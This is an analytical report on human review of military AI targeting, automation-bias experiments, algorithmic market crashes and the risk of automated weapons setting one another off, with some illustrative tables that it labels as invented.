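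The shortest review times cited in public debate come from press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the system was wrong about 10% of the time in a check of several hundred names.

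The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* likewise says that under Israeli military principles, only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. But they rely on another press report, so the question remains open.

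If the officers' figures were right, 20 people could have approved all 37,000 names in about ten hours each, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Confirming that a target is a man would catch few of those errors. A commander can still make the final decision under such a procedure, so following the Israeli principle doesn't by itself show that the review was adequate.

### Experiments on trust and distrust

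Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a danger because the machine raised no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, contrasts it with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm despite evidence that it is reliable.

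Operator mistakes and database errors can both kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest military experimental study of automation bias (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints the abstract). Its researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to one of the researchers (Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect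 of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). This is the opposite of the automation bias that much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes will dominate. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It also compares trust in machines with trust in people, which doesn't show how well officers catch the mistakes of either. Suppose officers approve 90% of recommendations from human analysts and 80% of those from AI, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. They would trust the AI less but still approve four out of five of its errors. More detail could make this worse if it raises approval of good and bad recommendations alike. People may also take more care in an experiment than they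 would weeks into a war.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes, because they deliberately made some of the advice in their experiment wrong. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of a partly hidden aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was described as having "undergone extensive testing" or as still being tested.

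Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians did. The cadets' rate was 8.5% when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, and whether the source was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. This is roughly what an army would want, since trust should depend on a source's test record rather than on whether it is a machine.

The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians, and suggest that military training may be part of the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice rounds before any advice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, when guessing would give 50%. Skill could therefore explain much of the difference, because people who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to follow advice and can tell when it is wrong. An analyst's skill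 might not protect them from a bad recommendation about something they can't see. The groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later.

Testers should divide the number of errors that people accept by the number of errors they were shown, not by the total number of trials. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. Those trials appear to include some in which the algorithm was right. If they do, the civilians followed more than 9% of its wrong advice.

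In a third experiment, labels like those from recognition software made no detectable difference to officer cadets' choices about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 Australian cadets to guard a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a gun, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels, and some of the labels were wrong. Cadets were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

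With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. More importantly, the cadets could see the stranger, and Dobos and colleagues think they relied on what they saw. An analyst reading a database entry about a building in another country can't see the building. Together, the three experiments give little support to the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends, but none tested people who had worked for weeks with a usually reliable system and had no easy way to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly from outside the military, in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better models could therefore make reviewers less watchful.

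### Planting errors in an exercise

The best way to find out how a particular team performs is to give it realistic work with known errors hidden in it. The team should use the actual software, databases and chain of command, and it shouldn't know which items are false or how many there are.

Some of the planted errors should come from the model, such as a tractor labeled "launcher" with 95% confidence. Others should be outdated records. For example, testers can list a building as a barracks, supply recent imagery showing a playground, and put an analyst's note about the change in a separate tool. Testers should also remove a few real targets from the model's output to see whether the team finds anything the software missed.

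Testers then vary the tempo and keep everything else the same. Here are invented results for a team of 20 that receives 50 planted errors at each tempo:

| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Planted errors caught | Valid targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72 | 46 of 50 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 38 of 50 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 15 of 50 | 5% |

If 1% of real recommendations are wrong, this team would approve about one wrong target every six days at the slowest tempo, 2.4 a day at the middle tempo and 35 a day at the fastest. From the middle tempo to the fastest, the number of targets rises fivefold, but the number of wrong approvals rises almost fifteenfold. A commander could use such a table to limit how many targets a team may approve in a day. The last column is necessary because a team could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation.

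Fifty errors give only a rough estimate, since a catch rate of 38 out of 50 has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way and describes only one team. Testers should repeat the exercise with several teams and report each one's result, because an average can hide a team that catches almost nothing. Some teams should do the same work without the AI to show whether it helps. Shoker and Dorsey make a related point about an AI assistant that, according to the Pentagon, cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it doesn't measure whether the information was right.

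For each error, testers should record who saw it, what they checked, and where in the chain someone stopped it. If imagery analysts catch most outdated records and commanders catch none, the commanders' approval adds little protection against that kind of error. Testers should also ask people why they accepted the errors they missed, because assuming the software had checked something calls for a different remedy from having no time to look.

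Planted errors should be rare, because a team that finds an error in every ten targets will start to search for them. At one error in 100 targets, an exercise with 50 errors requires 5,000 targets, or five days' work at 1,000 a day. Testers can shorten the exercise by planting errors more often, but should then treat the catch rate as optimistic.

The exercise should run on a copy of the target database. If testers planted false records in the live one and failed to remove them all, they could cause the kind of strike they were trying to prevent.

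## How trading algorithms turned confusing data into crashes

On several occasions, trading algorithms have reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Exchanges record orders and trades as they happen, so investigators could reconstruct some of these events almost second by second.

The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that oversee US futures and share markets.

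### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. Investors who own shares can sell E-Minis as a hedge. If share prices fall, the profit on the futures offsets some of the loss on the shares.

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Traders call this total the market's depth. A large sale uses up the buy orders at the best price first, and the seller then has to accept lower and lower prices, so the same sale moves the price further when depth is low.

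**2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the company was Waddell & Reed, which chose the settings for a selling algorithm supplied by Barclays Capital. The algorithm was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

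The rule has some logic, because a big seller can usually sell more without pushing the price down when many contracts are changing hands. The algorithm therefore used volume as a sign of willing buyers, but it had no minimum price. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, selling that many took 20 minutes.

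**2:41 to 2:44 p.m.** High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms trade often but seldom hold much. Together they held about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally keep, and they now sold about 2,000 of them. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in these four minutes. Volume rose, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, and the E-Mini's price fell by about 3%.

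Between **2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m.**, the fast traders bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the regulators' staff compared to passing a hot potato. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and depth shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of its level that morning.

The volume figures were correct, but they had stopped being a useful guide to demand. A contract that passes through ten traders' hands adds ten to the volume, even if none of them wants to keep it. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said the fund's order needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. There weren't enough of them between 2:32 and 2:45, when some longer-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net and others bought only about 50,000.

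**2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market. It did so because a run of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would have moved the E-Mini's price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then found a new starting price by auction, as it does at the beginning of each day.

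Selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were climbing. It averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall and nearly 7,000 during the recovery.

### How the crash reached individual shares

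On 6 May, traders called arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares. When the E-Mini became cheaper than the shares it represented, they bought E-Minis and sold the shares, or sold SPY, a fund that holds the whole index. These trades, which normally keep prices in the two markets close together, pushed share prices down, and SPY fell by more than 6% in under five minutes.

At about 2:45, just before the futures market began to recover, buyers of individual shares began to disappear. Many of the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused trading automatically. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, these pauses began when prices moved past preset limits. Doubts about whether the data was reliable mattered mainly afterwards, when the firms' staff had to decide whether to start trading again.

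They asked whether the price moves were errors in the data. They also looked at their losses and risk limits, and wondered whether their systems could handle so much trading. Some feared that the exchanges would cancel one half of a deal and leave them holding the other. Several firms said they suspected a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, because so many prices fell at once.

Most of the prices were real, but firms could not easily confirm that from their own screens. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others offered to buy less, or only at much lower prices. Some went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Pulling back was a sensible precaution for each firm, much like a recognition model that abstains on unfamiliar images, but when so many did it together, they removed the buyers that every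 firm had been counting on.

Sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from small investors. Brokers that normally filled such orders from their own holdings began sending most of them to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. Some orders could be matched only with stub quotes, absurd prices that firms posted because market rules required them to always quote a price, so some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

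The damage was uneven. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, were made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Buyers returned as firms checked their data and systems, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the average number of further reactions that one automated reaction sets off. If the gain is g, one reaction leads to g more, which lead to g² more, and so on. When g is below 1, the total, counting the first reaction, is:

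1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original disturbance, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. With a gain above 1, the chain keeps growing until something outside it intervenes or nothing is left to sustain it.

A simplified model of the fund's algorithm shows how quickly this can change. Suppose that other investors trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract the algorithm sells leads to k further trades as fast traders pass it around. The algorithm sells 9% of the last minute's volume, so the volume V in minute t is:

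V(t) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(t − 1)

The loop gain is 0.09(1 + k). The table gives volume as a multiple of B, starting from B in the minute before the algorithm begins. Thirteen minutes is roughly the time from the start of the sale to the pause. The values of k are invented, since nobody has measured the real value.

| Further trades per contract (k) | Loop gain | Volume after 13 minutes | Volume in the long run |
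|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1 × B | 1.1 × B |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2 × B | 2.2 × B |
| 10 | 0.99 | 13 × B | 100 × B |
| 11 | 1.08 | 24 × B | No limit |

With one more follow-on trade per contract, volume grows without limit instead of rising a hundredfold. The difference is small at first. After five minutes, volume is 7.3 times B with the extra trade and 5.9 times B without it, and random variation could hide that gap. A short trial may therefore fail to show whether the gain is just below or just above 1. This uncertainty hardly matters for safety, because a gain of 0.99 is also dangerous.

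In the real market, trading during the fund's 20-minute sale ran at roughly three times the day's average rate, far short of a hundredfold rise. The fund's 75,000 contracts made up less than 9% of the volume in that time, so more than 830,000 contracts changed hands, or about 15% of the day's total. In this model, a threefold rise corresponds to a gain of about 0.67. Even that is probably too high for the algorithm's own loop, because frightened investors were also trading more. The gain may have been much higher for a few seconds at the worst moment.

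For high volume to make prices fall, the market needs a second loop, in which lower prices trigger more sales. Let s be the value of automatic sales that a 1% fall triggers, and let D be the value of sales it takes to push the price down by 1%. Each dollar of automatic sales then leads to another s/D dollars of sales, and this ratio is the gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that s is $20 million and D is $100 million. The gain is 0.2 and the fall soon dies out. If nine-tenths of the buyers leave and the selling rules stay the same, D drops to about $10 million and the gain rises to 2.

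On 6 May, the E-Mini's market depth fell by about 99% between the morning and 2:45 p.m. A test of the same algorithms on a calm day, with all the usual buyers present, could have accurately measured a low gain for those conditions.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff described a chain of events that began when the fund sold into a market already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit", and his *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) listed the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before mentioning the sale. Others thought the staff had blamed the wrong trader.

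CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, defended the fund in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), calling the sale a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. It noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running, and that market sentiment had turned before the sale started.

The last point is fair, but the percentages are weak evidence. The algorithm's target was 9% of the volume, so its share would have stayed near 9% whether the market was calm or crashing. The 1.3% compares 20 minutes of selling with a whole day of trading. CME Group also had an interest in the answer, because the fall began in its own market.

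The recovery is better evidence for the exchange's side. The fund sold more contracts after the pause than before it, and sold them faster, yet prices rose, so its sale alone can't have been enough to cause a crash. The sale may still have started this one, because market depth was far lower at 2:45 than after buyers came back.

Eric Hunsader, head of the market data firm Nanex, called the fund's algorithm a red herring. He told Euromoney that one trader had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and then sold them all within 50 milliseconds. That sale used up the buy orders at all ten price levels that traders can see. In his view, it also forced so many shares and funds to reprice at once that the resulting data overwhelmed the systems that process it. If he is right, the immediate trigger was a fast trader. But 3,000 contracts were worth only about $165 million, less than 3% of that morning's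 depth, so his account can be right only if the market had already lost most of its buyers.

Nanex also argued that the fund only made offers that waited for a buyer and never used orders that would execute at once. A waiting offer doesn't use up buy orders, so it pushes the price down less directly. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which immediately accept the best price available.

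In *The Flash Crash*, the most detailed study of the fast traders, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-Mini transaction, with account numbers, on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted the accounts by their trading on the three earlier days, then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price.

Two groups, "market makers" and the faster high-frequency traders, traded in and out during the day. The market makers normally bought when the price fell, which cushioned the fall, but that pattern changed during the crash. The high-frequency traders normally bought in the seconds when the price rose and sold when it fell, and they kept doing so on 6 May. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, 8% of what the fund wanted to sell.

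Even with this finding, the high-frequency traders could have made the crash worse, because programs that behave exactly as usual can do so if they usually sell into a falling market. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in a 2014 draft they still wrote that the traders had contributed to it. In the abstract of the final version, they report only that the traders' pattern didn't change. Testers who checked any one of these programs for unusual behaviour would therefore have found nothing.

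The study and the official account are also not fully independent. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, and the regulators' staff drew partly on an early version of the study, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be.

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, of helping to cause it. They said he had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel to mislead other traders about supply and demand. In its complaint, the CFTC (2015) described an algorithm that filled the order book with large offers to sell at several prices just above the market. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the price dropped. When Sarao switched the algorithm off, the price usually went back up, and he profited from the swings. He made about $6.4 million on the 12 days that the CFTC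 picked as examples. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

Early reviews had missed him. Within a week of the crash, CME Group said it had found no evidence of improper trading by its customers. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* said there had been no market manipulation. Investigators who have found a plausible cause may stop looking for people who fed the system false data.

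But the guilty plea doesn't show that Sarao caused the crash. The CFTC itself said that he used the same method on many days, and that the price typically recovered without a similar collapse. He had also switched the algorithm off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, though his false orders may have helped drive buyers away earlier in the afternoon. In response to the case, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market did not cause the crash, and said that regulators had agreed. That is hard to reconcile with the staff report, which places the first of the two crises in the E-Mini.

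The regulators' account of why the market was fragile holds up well. Their explanation of why the fall started when it did is weaker, and that question may never be settled because several large orders arrived within minutes of each other. Nearly every explanation of the crash depends on a shortage of buyers, so a tester who copied only the trigger, whatever it was, would probably fail to reproduce the crash.

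### Knight Capital's faulty router

Knight Capital, a large US broker, used software called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, an error at the firm caused SMARS to turn 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight lost more than $460 million.

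The failure began when Knight updated SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that this server still held old code. That code had once included a counter that stopped it from sending orders when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested the old code. When the new orders reached that server, it kept buying and selling because the old code could no longer detect that they were complete.

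Knight's staff also ignored dozens of error messages that its systems produced before the unintended orders began, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015). Their first attempt at a repair then made things worse, because they removed the new code from the servers where it worked and left all of them running the faulty version. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards and for failing to review how well its controls worked.

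This differed from a typical flash crash because Knight's router would have gone on trading even if no other program had reacted to it, and Knight itself bore most of the loss. Testers could have found the fault by running the old code on one server with a single order. But the order counter is a useful example of a feedback loop that prevents harm, since each completed trade should have made the next one less likely. When Knight broke that loop, the router's output no longer depended on the trades it had already completed.

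### False headlines and a misleading price

Some trading programs scan the news for certain words and buy or sell before anyone has read the story. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 1% in roughly two minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

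A false headline can also make prices rise. On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of new US tariffs. Reports then spread on social media, and later on television and a news wire, that a White House adviser had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% that morning, was soon up more than 3%. The White House called the story fake, and the gain disappeared almost as quickly.

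Nobody can say exactly how much of either move came from programs, because people were also trading on the news. The second case would have been hard for any filter to catch. The claim was plausible, several outlets had repeated it, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, after which the S&P 500 closed up 9.5%. The outlets were copying one another, so their repetition added no evidence, as with the reviewers in the previous section who all consult the same database.

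These two events needed less feedback than the crash of 2010. Many traders received the same false input at once, so prices could jump even if no program reacted to another program's trades. Prices went back once the input was corrected. This suggests that the loop gain was below 1 but doesn't prove it, since a fast denial can also interrupt a growing chain of reactions.

In October 2025, a misleading price triggered automatic sales on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Traders there borrow money to make bigger bets and put up other assets as collateral. Software keeps revaluing the collateral and, if its value drops too far, closes the trader's bets and sells the collateral without human approval. Some traders used USDe, a token designed to stay worth about one dollar, as collateral.

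On 10 October, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. On Binance, the token USDe dropped to about 65 cents, while on other large markets it stayed close to a dollar. Binance's software valued collateral mainly at Binance's own prices, so it closed the positions of traders whose USDe would have covered their debts at the prices elsewhere. For example, if a trader owed $80 and had put up 100 USDe, the collateral would be worth about $100 on other markets but only $65 on Binance, $15 less than the debt.

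The sales could push the local price down further and trigger more sales, which is the s/D loop again. But this price doesn't explain the whole crash, because by Binance's timeline the wider market reached its low about 15 minutes before the steepest part of USDe's fall. Binance had a reason to prefer that conclusion, but its timeline is consistent with a general panic that the bad price made worse for some customers. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it calculated the price.

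Like the volume figures in 2010, the price was accurate, since people had sold USDe for 65 cents on Binance. A check for frozen or garbled data would therefore have missed the problem, but comparing the price with those on other exchanges would have revealed it immediately.

### Conditions that the crashes share

Five conditions recur in these events, though not every event had all of them. Some entries are marked "probably" or "unclear" because little is public about which programs traded and why.

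| Condition | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight, 2012 | White House tweet, 2013 | Tariff headline, 2025 | USDe on Binance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions faster than human checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common inputs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed triggers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Reactions that create new input | Yes | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Withdrawal of those who absorb shocks | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |

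Whether trading is too fast depends on how long people need to understand what is happening. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, a long time in electronic trading, but needed longer to find the fault. Denying false news takes at least a few minutes, so a program that trades within a second will always act before the denial.

Separate systems that share inputs can behave like one system. Ten firms may write their trading programs independently and still sell at the same moment because the programs all react to the same price or headline. An investigator should therefore count independent sources of information rather than firms.

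Fixed triggers cause trouble when many are set at similar levels. Suppose 100 programs each sell $1 million of shares once the price has fallen by a set percentage. If their triggers are spread evenly between 1% and 10%, each further percentage point of decline sets off about $11 million of sales. If all the triggers are set at 5%, no program sells until the price has fallen that far, and then they sell $100 million of shares at once. A test that stopped at a 4% fall would not detect this reaction.

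A feedback loop forms when programs' reactions change the data they receive next. Sales lower the price, and other programs then react to the lower price. In 2010, the trades also raised the volume, which the fund's algorithm used as an input. Knight's router failed without this feedback, so replaying recorded market data would have been enough to expose its fault. The same test would be misleading for the fund's algorithm, because recorded prices and volumes don't change in response to its orders.

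Simulations can easily leave out buyers' withdrawal, because the people who build them tend to assume a fixed supply of buyers. On 6 May, buyers also had rules for when to stop trading, and those rules responded to the same falling prices as the sellers' rules. Buyers began to return to the E-Mini market during its five-second pause, but they took about 15 minutes to return to individual shares, where each firm had paused separately and had to decide for itself when it was safe to resume.

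## Testing whether military systems could set one another off

Nobody has documented a flash war between automated military systems. The argument that one could happen comes mainly from comparing weapons with trading algorithms. Its best-known proponent is Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons.

### The argument for a flash war

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) begins with a single faulty weapon. The damage it can do depends on how dangerous its task is and on how long it keeps running before a person corrects it. If a weapon waits for approval before each attack, its operator can stop it after one mistake. An autonomous weapon might repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software might do the same at the same time.

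Having an enemy adds to the danger, because an army's opponents want its weapons to fail, whereas everyone who runs a nuclear power plant wants it to work safely. Rival armies also keep their software secret, so neither can find out beforehand how the two sides' systems will react to each other. They have good reason to, because an enemy who can predict a system's reactions can trick it into harmful ones. If the systems start to set each other off, no one has the authority to halt both sides the way an exchange can halt trading.

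Competition could push armies to automate anyway. In his 2018 essay for CNAS, Scharre writes that letting machines run the battlefield has clear advantages, even though accidents could make a conflict spiral out of control. Later, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the US would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but faster ones. Each side might remove people from decisions for fear that the other will, even if both would rather keep them. Scharre says fighting might take several decades to become too fast for people to control.

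Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how such fighting might start. In a crisis, two countries station drone swarms close to each other. Each swarm has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and may lose its chance to fire if it waits. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, so the swarm fires, and the other swarm fires back.

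They compare this with an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. The rise took weeks and ended only when one of the sellers stepped in, so even a slow loop can escape notice.

Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and use the scenario to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. They accept that the scenario wouldn't apply to a war in which only one side had them.

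### Comparing weapons with markets

Market crashes share up to five conditions, and the table shows how far each applies to four kinds of military system. The entries are judgements based on how such systems work, since there are no records of a military cascade to check them against.

| Condition | Missile defence | Drone swarms | Cyber operations | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions faster than human checks | In automatic mode | If autonomous | Yes | Only if approval is a formality |
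| Common inputs | Within one side | Within one swarm | Often | Within one side |
| Fixed triggers | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Reactions that create new input | Sometimes | Yes | If defences strike back | Yes, over hours or days |
| Loss of whatever absorbs shocks | If interceptors run low | If swarms move close together | If links to operators fail | If reviewers run out of time |

Missile defences are fast, but they usually target an incoming missile rather than whoever launched it, so the other side's systems have little to react to. They can still start a chain of reactions by threatening an aircraft. Scharre recounts that in 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in a fatal error, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 from its own side. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody was killed. The response came from a human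 pilot rather than an automated system, and the incident went no further.

In theory, drone swarms fit the market comparison best, because each swarm senses the other's movements and shots. But Scharre says most of the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine are remotely controlled and don't work together. Experts also disagree about how fast swarms would have to decide. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, uses a RAND classification that counts some swarms among the systems slow enough for people to work with, whereas Altmann and Sauer expect reactions within a split second. Distance probably explains much of the difference. If two swarms each fly towards the other at 30 metres per second, they meet in five seconds from 300 metres apart, but in more than eight minutes from 30 km apart.

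The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders in cyber and electronic warfare have to let software respond because a human decision would take too long. Most automatic defences only block traffic or disconnect a computer, which gives the attacker's software little to retaliate against. A loop of retaliation becomes more likely if defences counter-attack automatically. These counter-attacks may hit the wrong country's computers, since attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines.

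Decision-support systems form a slower feedback loop. A strike makes the enemy move, the movement produces new data, and the software recommends new targets. The foundation considers the risk of escalation limited because a person approves each action, but that protection weakens if the person has only 20 seconds to review each target.

### What could interrupt an exchange

Trading programs can react within milliseconds, but weapons take time to reach their targets. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 km. During the Cold War, long-range ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and Altmann and Sauer say this delay gave people time to double-check false alarms. The delay is less useful if software responds to the launch rather than the arrival. There is also little delay with jamming, which works almost at once, or with weapons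 a few hundred metres away.

Armies also have no equivalent of a market price, a single number that thousands of trading programs can react to. Two armies use different sensors, and most events are visible only to nearby units, so a false engagement is more likely to spread among neighbouring units than along a whole front. Jamming of satellite navigation is an exception because it can affect every receiver in a region, including those of the side doing the jamming.

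Most attacks also still need a person's order. Altmann and Sauer quote Work as saying in 2016, while still in office, that the US would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than human reactions. But he conceded that a rival more willing to trust machines might force the US to reconsider. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, argues more broadly that common fears about military AI often ignore the larger process through which armed forces decide to use force, and it rates the real risk as low. This argument works well for planned strikes but less well for a ship's gun in automatic mode, which fires without a further human decision.

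Even after machines have exchanged fire, political leaders can choose not to continue. A study by RAND, a US research organisation, found that single technologies usually make it easier for deterrence to fail but aren't the main cause, and that the risk is greatest where several technologies work together. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run in early 2023 as a randomised trial, to test whether uncertainty about a rival's use of AI changed how people handled the crisis. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. The random assignment makes this better evidence than most war games provide, but the trial tested how people respond to a rival that has AI, so it doesn't show what automated weapons would do to each other before anyone made a decision.

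These objections make it unlikely that today's weapons could fight a whole war at machine speed. They are less convincing against the possibility that automated systems stationed close together could fire on one another for a minute or two, which could kill people before leaders had made any decision. Testers should concentrate on these short exchanges.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles.

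According to Scharre's interview with 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50/50, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

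Software could have made one of Petrov's checks if its designers had required radar confirmation. His doubt about a five-missile attack is harder to automate because it came from thinking about what the Americans would want to achieve.

The case proves that a person can stop such an error, but it is little evidence of how often people would. Petrov could have made the right choice even if officers in his position did so only 5% of the time. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack, so war might not have followed even if he had sent one. People also make the wrong choice, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

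Altmann and Sauer mention several other false alarms, including one that occurred after someone accidentally loaded a training tape into a warning system. People held back each time, which is better evidence than one case. But the sample is biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would have left few people to study it. A more reliable method is to give many duty officers a realistic alarm from one sensor, let them find that a second sensor shows nothing, and count how many report an attack.

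### How far one false engagement spreads

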